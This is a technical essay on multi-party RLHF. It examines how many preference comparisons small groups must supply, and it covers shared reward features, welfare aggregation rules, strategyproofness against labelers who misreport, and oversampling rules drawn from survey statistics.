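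In the earlier case of 100 parties, 99 care only about detail and warmth. Suppose the last one cares only about religious content and all the weight vectors have length 1. If the 99 divide their attention evenly, the eigenvalues are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The largest is about 50 times the smallest, and the proof's limit on the squared error in the features is about 1,650 times what it would be with three equal eigenvalues.

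The loss is smaller than that factor suggests, because the developer can always fit the last party separately. But the developer must then estimate the religious direction, which has 1,000 unknown entries, from that party's comparisons alone. The other 99 parties' data don't help, because those parties are indifferent to religious content and their labels don't depend on it.

Groups that disagree with the small one can help it, though. Reversing the sign of $\alpha_m$ leaves $\alpha_m\alpha_m^\top$ unchanged, so a large group that strongly dislikes religious content is as informative about the direction as one that likes it. The small group's own comparisons are then needed only to estimate whether it likes or dislikes religious content, and how strongly. Several small groups can also help each other. If 20 of them care about religious content and supply 100 comparisons each, the developer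 has 2,000 comparisons to estimate the direction.

Allowing for too few shared features causes a worse problem. If the developer set $r = 2$ in the example, the joint fit would use both directions for detail and warmth, because that improves its predictions for 99 parties instead of one. It would assign the last party almost no preference about religious content. The theorem excludes this error by assuming that the developer's $r$ is large enough.

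Other models of shared preferences need similar assumptions. Park and colleagues allow the shared features to be nonlinear functions of a pretrained model's features, but they assume that the true rewards belong to the chosen class and that people's weight vectors span the whole space of shared features. Zhong and colleagues say that Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) replace fixed parties with a low-rank model of how each user's context interacts with the features of prompts and responses. If a user's context fully determined their weights, such a model could predict the preferences of someone who had supplied no comparisons. But this would require assuming that people with the same recorded context want the same things, which is a strong assumption and hard to check for a group with little data.

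Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proposes a weaker diversity condition for models that give each user a separate policy. The users' weights need to span only the directions that can change which response is best for someone, because errors in other directions do no harm. The smallest eigenvalue of the diversity matrix also only needs to be above zero under every model the developer considers possible. Even 0.01 is enough, so one small group can supply a direction by itself.

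Kang's main theorem concerns a learner that keeps collecting comparisons. The learner's regret is the total reward users lose because the response it ranks highest isn't their best one. If the diversity condition holds, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs. In a companion theorem, Kang states that without diversity, regret must grow at least logarithmically on at least one problem. Kang concludes that diversity is both sufficient and necessary for keeping regret bounded.

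The claim that diversity is necessary is doubtful. Kang's theorem for offline data doesn't assume diversity. It assumes that the possible models form a compact set and that each user's best response always leads the next best by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, any model that recommends wrong responses must fit the data worse by at least a fixed amount. The online learner gives each response with at least a constant fraction of the starting model's probability, so the same reasoning would bound its regret too. The assumptions therefore seem to guarantee diversity, in which case the companion theorem would never apply.

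The offline theorem also gives small groups less protection than its fast rate suggests. The error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a rate that depends on the square of the smallest average difference in fit across all users. If a model is wrong only about a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons, the average difference is at most one-hundredth of the difference within that group. The bound may then require up to 10,000 times as many total comparisons as it would if everyone belonged to the group. Kang also assumes that all comparisons use responses drawn from the same starting model, so no group has a systematic gap in its data that other groups don't share.

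### Simulations with known rewards

Simulations can test how much sharing helps, because researchers know the true rewards. The 24 parties in Zhong and colleagues' simulation form three clusters of eight. Each cluster cares about one of three shared features, and each party's weight on that feature is within 5% of its cluster's average. The responses also have 21 features that don't affect anyone's reward. In each cluster, four parties have $n$ comparisons and four have $2n$, where $n$ ranges from 150 to 3,000. The researchers drew new labels 100 times for each value of $n$.

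The method lost less Nash welfare at every sample size than three alternatives: fitting each party separately, fitting a single reward to everyone with each comparison weighted equally, and fitting a single reward with each party weighted equally. The separate fits improved with more data, but both single-reward fits kept losing a substantial amount because no single reward can represent three clusters with different preferences.

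The welfare results combine two effects, since only the joint method was pessimistic. A separate measurement isolates the benefit of sharing features:

| Comparisons from the smaller parties | Error of joint fit | Error of separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 |
| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 |

At $n = 3{,}000$, the error of the separate fits is 1.9 times as large. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so separate fits would need about 3.6 times as many comparisons to eliminate the difference.

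For 24 parties, 24 features and three shared directions, the theoretical bracket is about 44 for the joint fit and 30 for separate fits, which would have predicted the opposite result. Counting unknowns gives a better prediction. The joint fit has 135 unknowns and the separate fits have 576, which suggests that the error of the separate fits is $\sqrt{576/135}$, or about 2.1, times that of the joint fit. This supports the view that sharing helps with far fewer parties than the proof requires, at least on average.

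But the simulation is an easy test of sharing. The three clusters are equally large, so every shared feature matters to eight parties. Each party with less data is in a cluster with four others that have twice as much data and nearly the same preferences, and no party cares about something that the rest ignore.

Kang's simulations are similarly limited. They don't show what happens to a small group with unusual preferences, because every user was equally likely to supply a comparison, and Kang checked that the users in the online test were diverse. In that test, ten users shared ten features, and each had 100 prompts with 100 possible responses. Most of the regret came early in runs of 400,000 rounds. In the offline tests, with 10, 50 or 100 users and up to 100,000 comparisons, regret fell roughly exponentially.

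### Language models with a small minority

Mukherjee and colleagues tested sharing on language models with much smaller groups. They compared sharing with MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and trains one policy to maximise the lowest group reward, so it combines separate estimates with egalitarian welfare.

The first experiment repeated a small MaxMin-RLHF test on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, while varying the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results got worse as its share fell, and came close to the majority's only at a share of about 20%. That figure comes from one task at one dataset size, and it isn't a general threshold, because a minority with 20% of 1,000 comparisons has far less data than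 one with 1% of a million.

SharedRep-RLHF adds a layer shared by all groups to the reward model, followed by separate weights for each group. Its test on IMDb used modified preferences. The majority's score measured only conciseness, while the minority's gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness. These scores generated the preference labels, so no people took part.

Sentiment mattered only to the minority, so this experiment shows what happens when a small group alone cares about a feature. If both groups' scores use the same measure of conciseness, we can also work out the sentiment score by subtracting 0.3 times the conciseness score from the minority's score and dividing by 0.7. Each cell gives the result for MaxMin-RLHF, then for SharedRep-RLHF:

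| Minority's share | Minority's score | Conciseness | Implied sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590, 0.687 | 0.445, 0.693 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.628, 0.690 | 0.567, 0.670 | 0.65, 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.647, 0.706 | 0.592, 0.767 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.673, 0.725 | 0.523, 0.750 | 0.74, 0.71 |

SharedRep-RLHF gave the minority a higher score at every share, although a policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.808. Conciseness accounted for about 84% of the total gain across the four rows. Sentiment improved only a little at the three smaller shares and got slightly worse at 20%. The theory predicts this pattern, because the majority's comparisons helped with the feature that both groups valued but contained no information about how much the minority valued sentiment.

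The conciseness column also shows that poor data on a minority can hurt the majority. When the majority supplied 99% of the comparisons, it scored only 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.848 under a policy trained on the true rewards. The majority's reward model had plenty of data, so the low score probably came from the policy following a poor estimate of the minority's reward.

The second task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a policy model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both groups gave 20% of the weight to correctness. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style. The win rate is how often a policy's answers beat those of a policy trained on the true rewards, when judged by the minority's preferences.

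| Minority's share | Score, MaxMin-RLHF | Score, SharedRep-RLHF | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Sharing helped when the minority supplied at most 10% of the data and hurt when it supplied 15% or 20%. One explanation is that once the minority has enough data for a usable reward model of its own, the bias from a shared layer shaped mainly by the majority may outweigh the reduction in variance, especially when the groups disagree about length.

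However, sample size can't explain the whole pattern. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep-RLHF did best with the smallest minority. More data from a group shouldn't lower its score, so some of these differences probably come from the training process. The results are reasonable evidence that sharing can help very small groups, but they don't show at what minority percentage it stops helping.

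All these experiments vary how many comparisons the groups supply, but none deliberately varies which responses each group compares. Zhong and colleagues give every party the same 24 pairings. Mukherjee and colleagues divide their IMDb data between the groups at random, and Kang draws every user's comparison responses by the same rule. So the experiments don't test whether comparisons from large groups can make up for missing ones when a small group has never seen a certain kind of response.

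A small change to Zhong and colleagues' simulation would test this. Many of its responses have a unique feature that doesn't affect anyone's reward. If the researchers removed one such response from a single party's comparisons, a separate fit couldn't determine whether that party cared about the response's unique feature. A joint fit could learn from the other 23 parties that they don't, and then predict the response's value from the three features that matter. The prediction would be right in the simulation because the parties there share those three features. If the researchers also gave that party a hidden preference for the unique feature, they could measure how badly the joint fit fails when a small group is an exception.

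## Does the requirement change with the rule for combining groups?

The rule for combining groups changes which responses each group's data must cover. To maximise the average reward, the developer needs each group's data to cover the target policy. A rule that measures each group's gain from a baseline also requires data that connect the target to that baseline. If preferences can be cyclic, each group must have compared the target with every rival response. A rule designed to discourage false answers requires coverage of every policy. When the developer can give different groups different answers, the limit on a group's loss depends mainly on how many of its own members supply comparisons.

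### Where each group's scale starts

Nash and egalitarian welfare need a zero point for each party's values, and preference data can't determine one. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues set each party's zero at the response it likes least, so a party's value for a policy was the policy's gain in reward over that response. This choice needs no outside information, because adding a constant to all of a party's rewards leaves the gains unchanged. But the developer must estimate how bad the worst response is, so the data must cover that response as well as the target policy.

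In this invented example, response C is the worst for both groups. The majority's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. The minority's rewards for A and B are 1 and 2, and its reward for C is either 0 or −2.

| Minority's reward for C | Gains from A (majority, minority) | Gains from B (majority, minority) | Nash welfare of A and B | Egalitarian welfare of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.73, **2** | 1, **2** |
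| −2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | **3**, 2.83 | **3**, 2 |

No sensible policy would give C, but the choice between A and B depends on the minority's reward for it. If the minority detests C, its gains from A and B are both larger, so it no longer counts as badly off under A and loses the response it prefers. Comparisons between A and B can't show how much the minority dislikes C, so with this zero point the extra coverage is a real requirement, not an artefact of the proof.

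The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the main proof shows how much coverage is necessary. It limits the underestimate of party $m$'s gain to

$$2\,\Gamma\,\left\lVert \Sigma_m^{-1/2}\left(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-\bar\phi(\pi_m^-)\right)\right\rVert$$

where $\pi_m^-$ is the policy that always gives party $m$ its worst response. For a language model, that response might be abuse or gibberish, which developers have little reason to show to annotators.

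The revised version of the paper removes this requirement by adding the same constant $C_0$ to every party's rewards. The bound then needs coverage only of the target policy, but the method now assumes that a hypothetical response whose features are all zero is worth the same amount, $C_0$, to every party. In the paper's simulation with 24 parties, for example, four of the nine responses to every prompt have no features that anyone cares about, so each is worth 8.5 to every party.

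Preference data can't test this assumption. Suppose one party cares only about detail, with a weight of 1, and another cares only about religious content. If the developer measures detail from a different starting point, so that every response scores 2 higher, the differences between responses don't change, so the labels don't either. But the first party's values all rise by 2, which makes the second party more likely to count as the worst off. The coverage coefficient also changes, because it measures how far the target policy is from the imaginary response.

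Utilitarian welfare ranks policies the same way wherever each party's zero point is set, because adding a constant to one party's values raises the average equally for every policy. The ranking does depend on the units of each party's rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these units come from how consistently people choose, so a party that answers more consistently gets larger reward differences and more influence on the average. Units don't affect the Nash welfare ranking if the zero point is fixed, because doubling all of one party's values doubles a two-party product for every policy. The constant $C_0$ weakens this advantage, since doubling a party's reward weights doesn't double $C_0$.

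Another option is to measure gains from a policy that the developer could keep using, such as the starting model. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) fix their reward scales this way by assuming that a known baseline policy has the same average reward on each scale. The data must then cover the difference between the target and the baseline. Annotators can provide this coverage by comparing new answers with the starting model's answers.

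Giving every group the same baseline value can hide an existing disadvantage. Suppose the starting model scores 8 with the majority and 2 with the minority on a satisfaction survey. One change would add 2 points to the majority's score and 1 to the minority's, and another would add 0.5 and 2. If the egalitarian rule compares gains, it picks the first change, because the smallest gain is 1 instead of 0.5. If it compares the resulting scores, it picks the second, which leaves the minority at 4 instead of 3.

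### When preferences form cycles

If each response has a reward, comparing some pairs of responses also gives information about other pairs. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, then A's exceeds C's by 2. Real preferences can violate this pattern. In an extreme example from Zhong and colleagues, everyone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards fits these preferences, and every response loses to another.

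For such cases, they look for a *von Neumann winner*, a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. For each party and each pair of responses, take the probability of choosing the first and subtract the probability of choosing the second. This margin lies between −1 and 1. Averaging the parties' margins with equal weight gives a matrix $N$, and the winner is the lottery $p$ that solves

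$$\max_p \min_q\; p^\top N q$$

where $q$ is an opposing lottery. In the cyclic example, the winner gives each response a probability of one third. It therefore gives B a third of the time, although everyone would rather have A. The paper's guarantee against unanimously disliked responses requires each party's preferences to be transitive, which rules out such cycles.

With limited data, the method estimates the margins from recorded choices. It then subtracts the penalty described earlier from each entry and solves the game by linear programming. The penalty for each entry depends on the party with the fewest comparisons of the corresponding pair.

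Coverage has to extend to every opposing response because a lottery's score is its result against the opponent that does best against it. Without rewards, comparisons of A with B and of B with C provide no information about A against C. A party that has never compared A with C might strongly prefer C, which could make C beat A overall. If a prompt has nine responses and the target always gives A, each party must have compared A with all eight others. The other 28 pairs don't enter the coverage coefficient, which compares each pair's frequency when the target is matched against an opponent to its frequency in the data.

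The paper tests the method in a simulation with two parties and three responses. Party 1 prefers A to B with probability 0.71, party 2 prefers B to A with probability 0.69, and both like C least. With equal weights, A beats B by only 0.021. Party 1 supplies $n$ comparisons and party 2 supplies $2n$, spread evenly over the three pairs, with $n$ between 400 and 4,000. Pooling the comparisons counts party 2 twice, so B appears to lead by 0.11. The pooled method then chooses B, and its loss stays at 0.021 however much data it has. Zhong and colleagues ran 500 repetitions at each sample size and report that their method's loss falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

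The benefit comes from weighting the parties equally, not from pessimism. At $n = 4{,}000$, the penalty is 0.10, about five times A's lead. No penalty applies when a response is compared with itself, so the pessimistic method hedges by randomizing between A and B. With the true margins, the published formulas give a lottery of about 60% A and 40% B, with a loss of 0.008. An equal-weight estimate without the penalty would pick A about 91% of the time and lose about 0.002 on average. The theoretical guarantee limits the loss to less than 1, the largest loss possible, only when $n$ reaches about 91,000.

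Every party in the simulation compares every pair, and the preferences contain no cycle. If party 2 had never compared A with C, the same formulas would give a penalty of 3.8 for that pair, and the probability of A would fall from 60% to 7%. This drop is too large. Even if party 2 always chose C over A, the average margin would be only −0.27, because party 1 prefers A. If the developer used −0.27 as the pessimistic margin, A would keep a probability of about 50%. Most of the drop is therefore due to the form of the penalty.

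### When a group may answer falsely

Groups that know how the developer combines their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain on average by answering as if they had different preferences. They show that pessimistic utilitarian welfare is not strategyproof.

In their example, one labeler cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Response A has features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has (3/4, 0). A gives each labeler 0.5, so its average value is 0.5, against 0.375 for B. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, A's apparent average falls to 0.25 and B wins. The first labeler then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

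To remedy this, they replace the average of the labelers' weights with the median for each feature. Suppose three labelers' weights on religious content are −1, 0.2 and 1. If the third reports 10 instead of 1, the average rises from 0.07 to 3.07, but the median stays at 0.2. The method then scores each policy by the lowest value it gets under any median that the labelers' confidence sets allow.

Errors in the estimated weights can still create an opening for false answers. With high probability, labeler $i$'s gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

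$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\left\lVert\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi)\right\rVert$$

where $k$ is the number of labelers. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ covers all policies because false answers might steer the developer to any of them. In the earlier example with detail and religious content, the target's coefficient was about 1 but the largest among the candidates was 10. Data that are good enough for choosing the policy may therefore be too narrow to rule out a benefit from lying.

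This limit depends on the labeler's own data, not on the worst-covered labeler's. Labelers can't change their own $\kappa_i$ because it depends on the response pairs they see, not on their answers. When $\kappa_i$ is large, the theorem can't rule out that the labeler would gain by lying, but this doesn't prove that they would.

Preventing all manipulation can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strictly strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare on some problem, even with unlimited data. Here $k$ is the number of labelers, so with ten labelers the limit is a tenth. The proof uses a classic voting result that such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options.

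The median method avoids this result by allowing small gains from lying and by assuming that a policy can set each feature's average independently of the others. The independence assumption is strong for language models because more detailed answers are usually longer.

The method also loses welfare because the median differs from the average. The term bounding this loss is of order $\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k}$, which shrinks only as the number of labelers, $k$, increases. But the bound's other term, for errors in the estimated weights, grows with $k$. Ignoring logarithms, halving the first term takes four times as many labelers. To keep the second term from growing, each labeler must then supply 16 times as many comparisons, for a total of 64 times as many.

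For small groups, the median has a more serious drawback. If 60 labelers put no weight on religious content and 40 put a weight of 1 on it, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0. The policy therefore gives no weight to the preferences of the 40, and collecting more comparisons or adding labelers in the same proportions would not change that. The bound on the difference between median and average can't hold for this population, so the bound must depend on preferences being spread symmetrically.

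### When groups weigh shared goals differently

A small group may need few comparisons of its own if it differs from other groups only in how much it cares about shared goals. Xiong and Singh study this case. All groups agree on how helpful, harmless or funny a response is, and the developer has a separate set of comparisons for each of these $m$ objectives. Group $g$ is satisfied if the policy's average rewards $z_1,\dots,z_m$ meet the condition

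$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i^{(g)} z_i^{\,p_g}\right)^{1/p_g}\ge c_g$$

The weights $\alpha_i^{(g)}$ describe the group's priorities, and $c_g$ describes its demands. The exponent $p_g$, which is at most 1, determines how far a high reward on one objective can offset a low one on another. The left side is a weighted average when $p_g = 1$, and the left side approaches the minimum reward as $p_g$ falls towards minus infinity.

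The reward vectors that satisfy a group form its target set. To reach a consensus, the method seeks a policy whose rewards are as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. It works in rounds:

1. Average the estimated reward vectors of the policies trained so far.
2. Find the nearest point in the overlap.
3. Train the next policy on a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights proportional to the shortfalls.

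For example, if helpfulness falls short by 0.3 and harmlessness by 0.1, the next round weights them three to one. Each round therefore has a linear objective, even though the groups' conditions are nonlinear. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The offline guarantee assumes that the developer already knows the groups' weights, so it contains no coverage term for any group. Instead, it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance for the worst-covered objective, which amounts to requiring coverage in every direction. In the example with detail and religious content, that eigenvalue is 0.01, even if the target policy changes only detail. The proof needs coverage in every direction because it bounds the reward error for every policy produced during training, so a different proof might need less.

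The developer still has to learn each group's weights. In the online version of the method, each group names the objective on which two responses differ most, and the developer estimates the weights from these reports. With three objectives, a group has only two free weights, compared with hundreds or thousands in a separate reward model. But no set of weights can represent a group with a different idea of what is helpful, such as one that finds a religious reply comforting when others find it intrusive.

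Xiong and Singh tested the consensus method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using two invented groups and two pairs of objectives. The method came closer to the target region than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. The researchers chose the groups' weights themselves, so the test provides no evidence about how much data a group must supply.

### When each group can get its own answers

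The methods so far produce one policy for everyone. If the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the model can answer each group differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies such group-conditioned policies. Its groups can overlap, so a user might be both young and an expert but can still receive only one answer. The method keeps a separate lottery for each group, mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, and updates the lotteries after each comparison.

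Each of $T$ users supplies one comparison. The error for group $k$ is the largest average margin by which any fixed lottery beats the policy among that group's members. If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the population, its error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T p_k}}$$

leaving out factors for the number of responses, the number of groups and the distance allowed from the starting model. The product $Tp_k$ is the expected number of users from the group. A group with a 1% share supplies about 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and its error limit is ten times the limit for the whole population. The smallest group's share affects only that group's limit.

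The formula has no coverage coefficient because the method controls which pairs users see. If it draws pairs uniformly from $m$ responses, the error bound contains a factor of $\sqrt{m(m-1)/2}$, since the comparisons have to cover every pair. If it favours responses that the current policy is likely to give, the factor falls to $\sqrt{m-1}$. With 100 responses, it then needs about one-fiftieth as many comparisons to reach the same bound. Neither guarantee applies to an existing dataset in which some group never saw certain responses.

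Brodkey and colleagues also measure *distortion*, the welfare a group would get from its best fixed lottery divided by the welfare it gets from the policy. A distortion of 1.25 means that the best fixed lottery would give the group 25% more welfare than the policy does. Distortion can fall below 1, because a policy that treats members of the group differently may give the group more welfare than any fixed lottery.

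Distortion can stay above 1 even with unlimited data. Suppose 17% of a group value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 83% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Users choose by the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by $\beta = 4$. A wins almost exactly half the comparisons, although its average value is 0.17 and B's is only 0.083. With one comparison per user, a developer can't tell that a few people care a great deal, and picking B gives a distortion of about 2.

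As data accumulate, the guaranteed limit on distortion approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.07 at $\beta = 4$. No method can improve on this limit in the worst case, but it falls to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give. Distortion also depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would reduce the distortion from about 2 to 1.08 without changing any choice.

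Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data and measured welfare from the ratings of held-out people. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over repeated runs. In the first column of results, people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and in the second they choose with noise.

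| Method | No noise | $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Same algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Each coffee equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Nash learning from human feedback finds a von Neumann winner for the population as a whole. This method and the other one that uses a single lottery for everyone raised welfare for the population but lowered it for several subgroups, so both did worse on this measure than serving coffee at random.

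The group-conditioned result is better than the theory guarantees. Without noise, the limit on distortion is infinite. At this sample size, the error limit for a group with a fifth of the population would be about 2.1, but no margin can exceed 1. The advantage over random serving was small and disappeared in the noisiest tests. At $\beta = 1$ and below, a group-conditioned policy trained on uniformly drawn pairs did slightly worse than random serving, probably because one noisy comparison per person was too little data to learn the subgroups' tastes.

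## How many comparisons should each group supply?

The number of comparisons a group must supply depends on how accurately the developer needs to know its preferences, not on its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of users needs as many comparisons as one that makes up 60%, if the data cover the target policy equally well for both. When the budget is too small to give every group that many, the best way to divide it depends on whether the developer wants to limit the largest error or the average error. In either case, small groups should usually supply a larger share of the comparisons than their share of the population.

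### The sample size for one group

When the developer fits each group separately, the bound on group $m$'s error has the form $c_m/\sqrt{n_m}$. Here $n_m$ is the number of comparisons from the group, and $c_m$ combines its coverage coefficient, the number of reward weights and the constants in the bound. An error of at most $\epsilon$ therefore requires

$$n_m \ge \left(\frac{c_m}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

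In the earlier example with a margin of $4/\sqrt{n}$, $c_m$ is 4, so an error of 0.2 takes 400 comparisons and an error of 0.1 takes 1,600.

A sample that mirrors the population is an expensive way to get this many comparisons from a small group. The developer would have to collect 160,000 comparisons to get 1,600 from a group with a 1% share. Pollsters have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* gives the example of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which would include too few Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates.

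The formula is better for comparing groups than for setting absolute numbers, because the constants in the bounds allow for the worst case and can be far too large for a particular dataset.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer can afford $N$ comparisons in total. To minimise the largest error, the developer should make all the errors equal. If one group's error were larger than the rest, moving some comparisons to that group would reduce the maximum. Equal errors require

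$$n_m = N\,\frac{c_m^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

This rule suits egalitarian welfare, because any group might turn out to be the worst off.

For utilitarian welfare with weights $w_m$, the quantity to minimise is the weighted average $\sum_m w_m c_m/\sqrt{n_m}$. One more comparison from group $m$ lowers it by about $w_m c_m/(2n_m^{3/2})$. At the best division this gain is the same for every group, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving a comparison from one group to another. It follows that

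$$n_m \propto (w_m c_m)^{2/3}$$

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general version of the two-thirds rule for classifiers and other predictors. If part of a group's error falls as $\sigma_m^2 n_m^{-p}$, the best $n_m$ is proportional to $(w_m\sigma_m^2)^{1/(p+1)}$, where $w_m$ is the group's population share. Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the two-thirds rule. The error model also has a term that shrinks with the total number of examples from all groups, as it might when groups share features. That term doesn't affect the best division, because moving an example between groups leaves the total unchanged.

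When the errors are small, the two-thirds rule also works for Nash welfare if each $w_m$ is replaced by the multiplier from the earlier proof. In the earlier example, with multipliers of 0.25 for the majority and 1 for the minority, the minority should supply about 72% of the comparisons if both groups have the same $c_m$, whatever the minority's share of the population. But the developer can't know the multipliers before collecting some data.

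### What oversampling costs

Consider 1,000 comparisons, a majority with a weight of 0.9, a minority with a weight of 0.1, and $c_m = 1$ for both:

| Allocation | Comparisons (majority, minority) | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900, 100 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Two-thirds rule | 812, 188 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| Intermediate | 690, 310 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
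| Equal | 500, 500 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Giving the minority more than its proportional share of comparisons can lower even the population's average error. With 900 majority and 100 minority comparisons, one more from the minority lowers the average error three times as much as one more from the majority, although the minority has only a ninth of the majority's weight. If the total stayed fixed, the minority could supply about three times its proportional number before the average error, after first falling, returned to 0.040. The minority's own error would by then have fallen from 0.100 to 0.057.

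Equal sampling more than halves the minority's error but raises the average error to 0.045. The developer could bring the average back to 0.040 by collecting 1,250 comparisons instead of 1,000. Proportional sampling would require 5,000 comparisons to reduce the minority's error to 0.045.

Oversampling the minority raises the average error more when the data cover that group poorly. With $c_m = 2$ for the minority, equalizing the errors takes 800 minority comparisons and 200 majority comparisons, and both errors are 0.071. The two-thirds rule assigns 268 comparisons to the minority and 732 to the majority, which lowers the average error to 0.045 but raises the minority's error to 0.122. Choosing better responses to compare could reduce the minority's $c_m$ and avoid much of this increase.

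Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in five datasets, including images, book reviews and census records. When they varied the groups' shares of the training data, each group's error could change considerably, but the population's error stayed nearly flat over the middle of the range. On a set of animal and vehicle pictures, the population's error rose sharply only when the smaller group's share fell below 10% or exceeded 80%.

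The square-root law fitted only some of their data. The estimated exponent $p$ was 0.47 and 0.54 for the two groups of pictures, but between about 0.02 and 0.21 in the other four datasets. At $p = 0.2$, halving this part of the error takes 32 times as many examples instead of four times as many, and the best minority share in the table would be 14% instead of 19%. These exponents describe prediction errors rather than errors in rewards, so they indicate only that more data may help less than the formula implies.

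Developers can estimate the constants from a pilot sample, but the estimates may be unreliable. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted their model, and used it to set each genre's share of the next batch. Averaged over ten trials, this method gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional sampling, without raising error across the whole population. Yet for a batch of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across the trials. A developer who uses a pilot should therefore set a minimum number of comparisons for every group.

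### Allocation rules from survey statistics

Survey statisticians have studied this problem since at least the 1920s. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, published by Statistics Canada, lists several rules for choosing the sample sizes. The best known is Neyman allocation, which makes each sample proportional to the size of the stratum times the standard deviation of the answers within it.

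If the standard deviations are equal, Neyman allocation is the same as proportional sampling and gives 900 and 100 in the example, while the two-thirds rule gives 812 and 188. They differ because Neyman allocation minimises the error of the overall average, in which independent errors from different strata partly cancel. The two-thirds rule minimises the average of the groups' separate errors, which can't cancel. If we treat $c_m/\sqrt{n_m}$ as a standard error, the standard error of the overall average is 0.0316 with proportional sampling, 0.0324 with the two-thirds rule and 0.0405 with equal sampling. To match the standard error of proportional sampling, the two-thirds rule needs 5% more comparisons and equal sampling needs 64% more.

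Moderate oversampling therefore increases error only slightly on either measure. The average of separate errors is more relevant for pessimistic methods, because their penalties don't account for errors cancelling out.

Bankier's power allocation, also on the Statistics Canada list, lets the statistician balance these aims by choosing an exponent $q$. It makes each stratum's sample size proportional to $X_m^q$ times the relative variation of its answers, where $X_m$ measures the stratum's size. If relative variation is the same in every stratum, $q = 1$ gives proportional sampling, $q = 0$ gives equal sampling and $q = 2/3$ gives the two-thirds rule. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) describes a related approach, with one parameter for the importance of large areas relative to small ones and another for the priority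 of the overall estimate.

A developer may find it easier to state the required accuracy than to choose an exponent. In *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012) look for the smallest total sample that keeps both the error in each stratum and the overall error within set limits. Suppose the developer in the example wants an error of at most 0.06 for each group and an average error of at most 0.04. The minority must supply 278 comparisons, and the majority then needs to supply 701. The total of 979 is less than the 1,000 that proportional sampling needs for the same average.

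### Sampling weights and welfare weights

Oversampling a group needn't give it more influence. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains that pollsters interview extra members of small groups, then weight the responses to correct for those groups' larger share of the sample. In multi-party RLHF with a separate reward for each group, the developer can collect more comparisons from a group to estimate its reward more accurately without changing the welfare weight $w_m$, which determines how much that reward counts.

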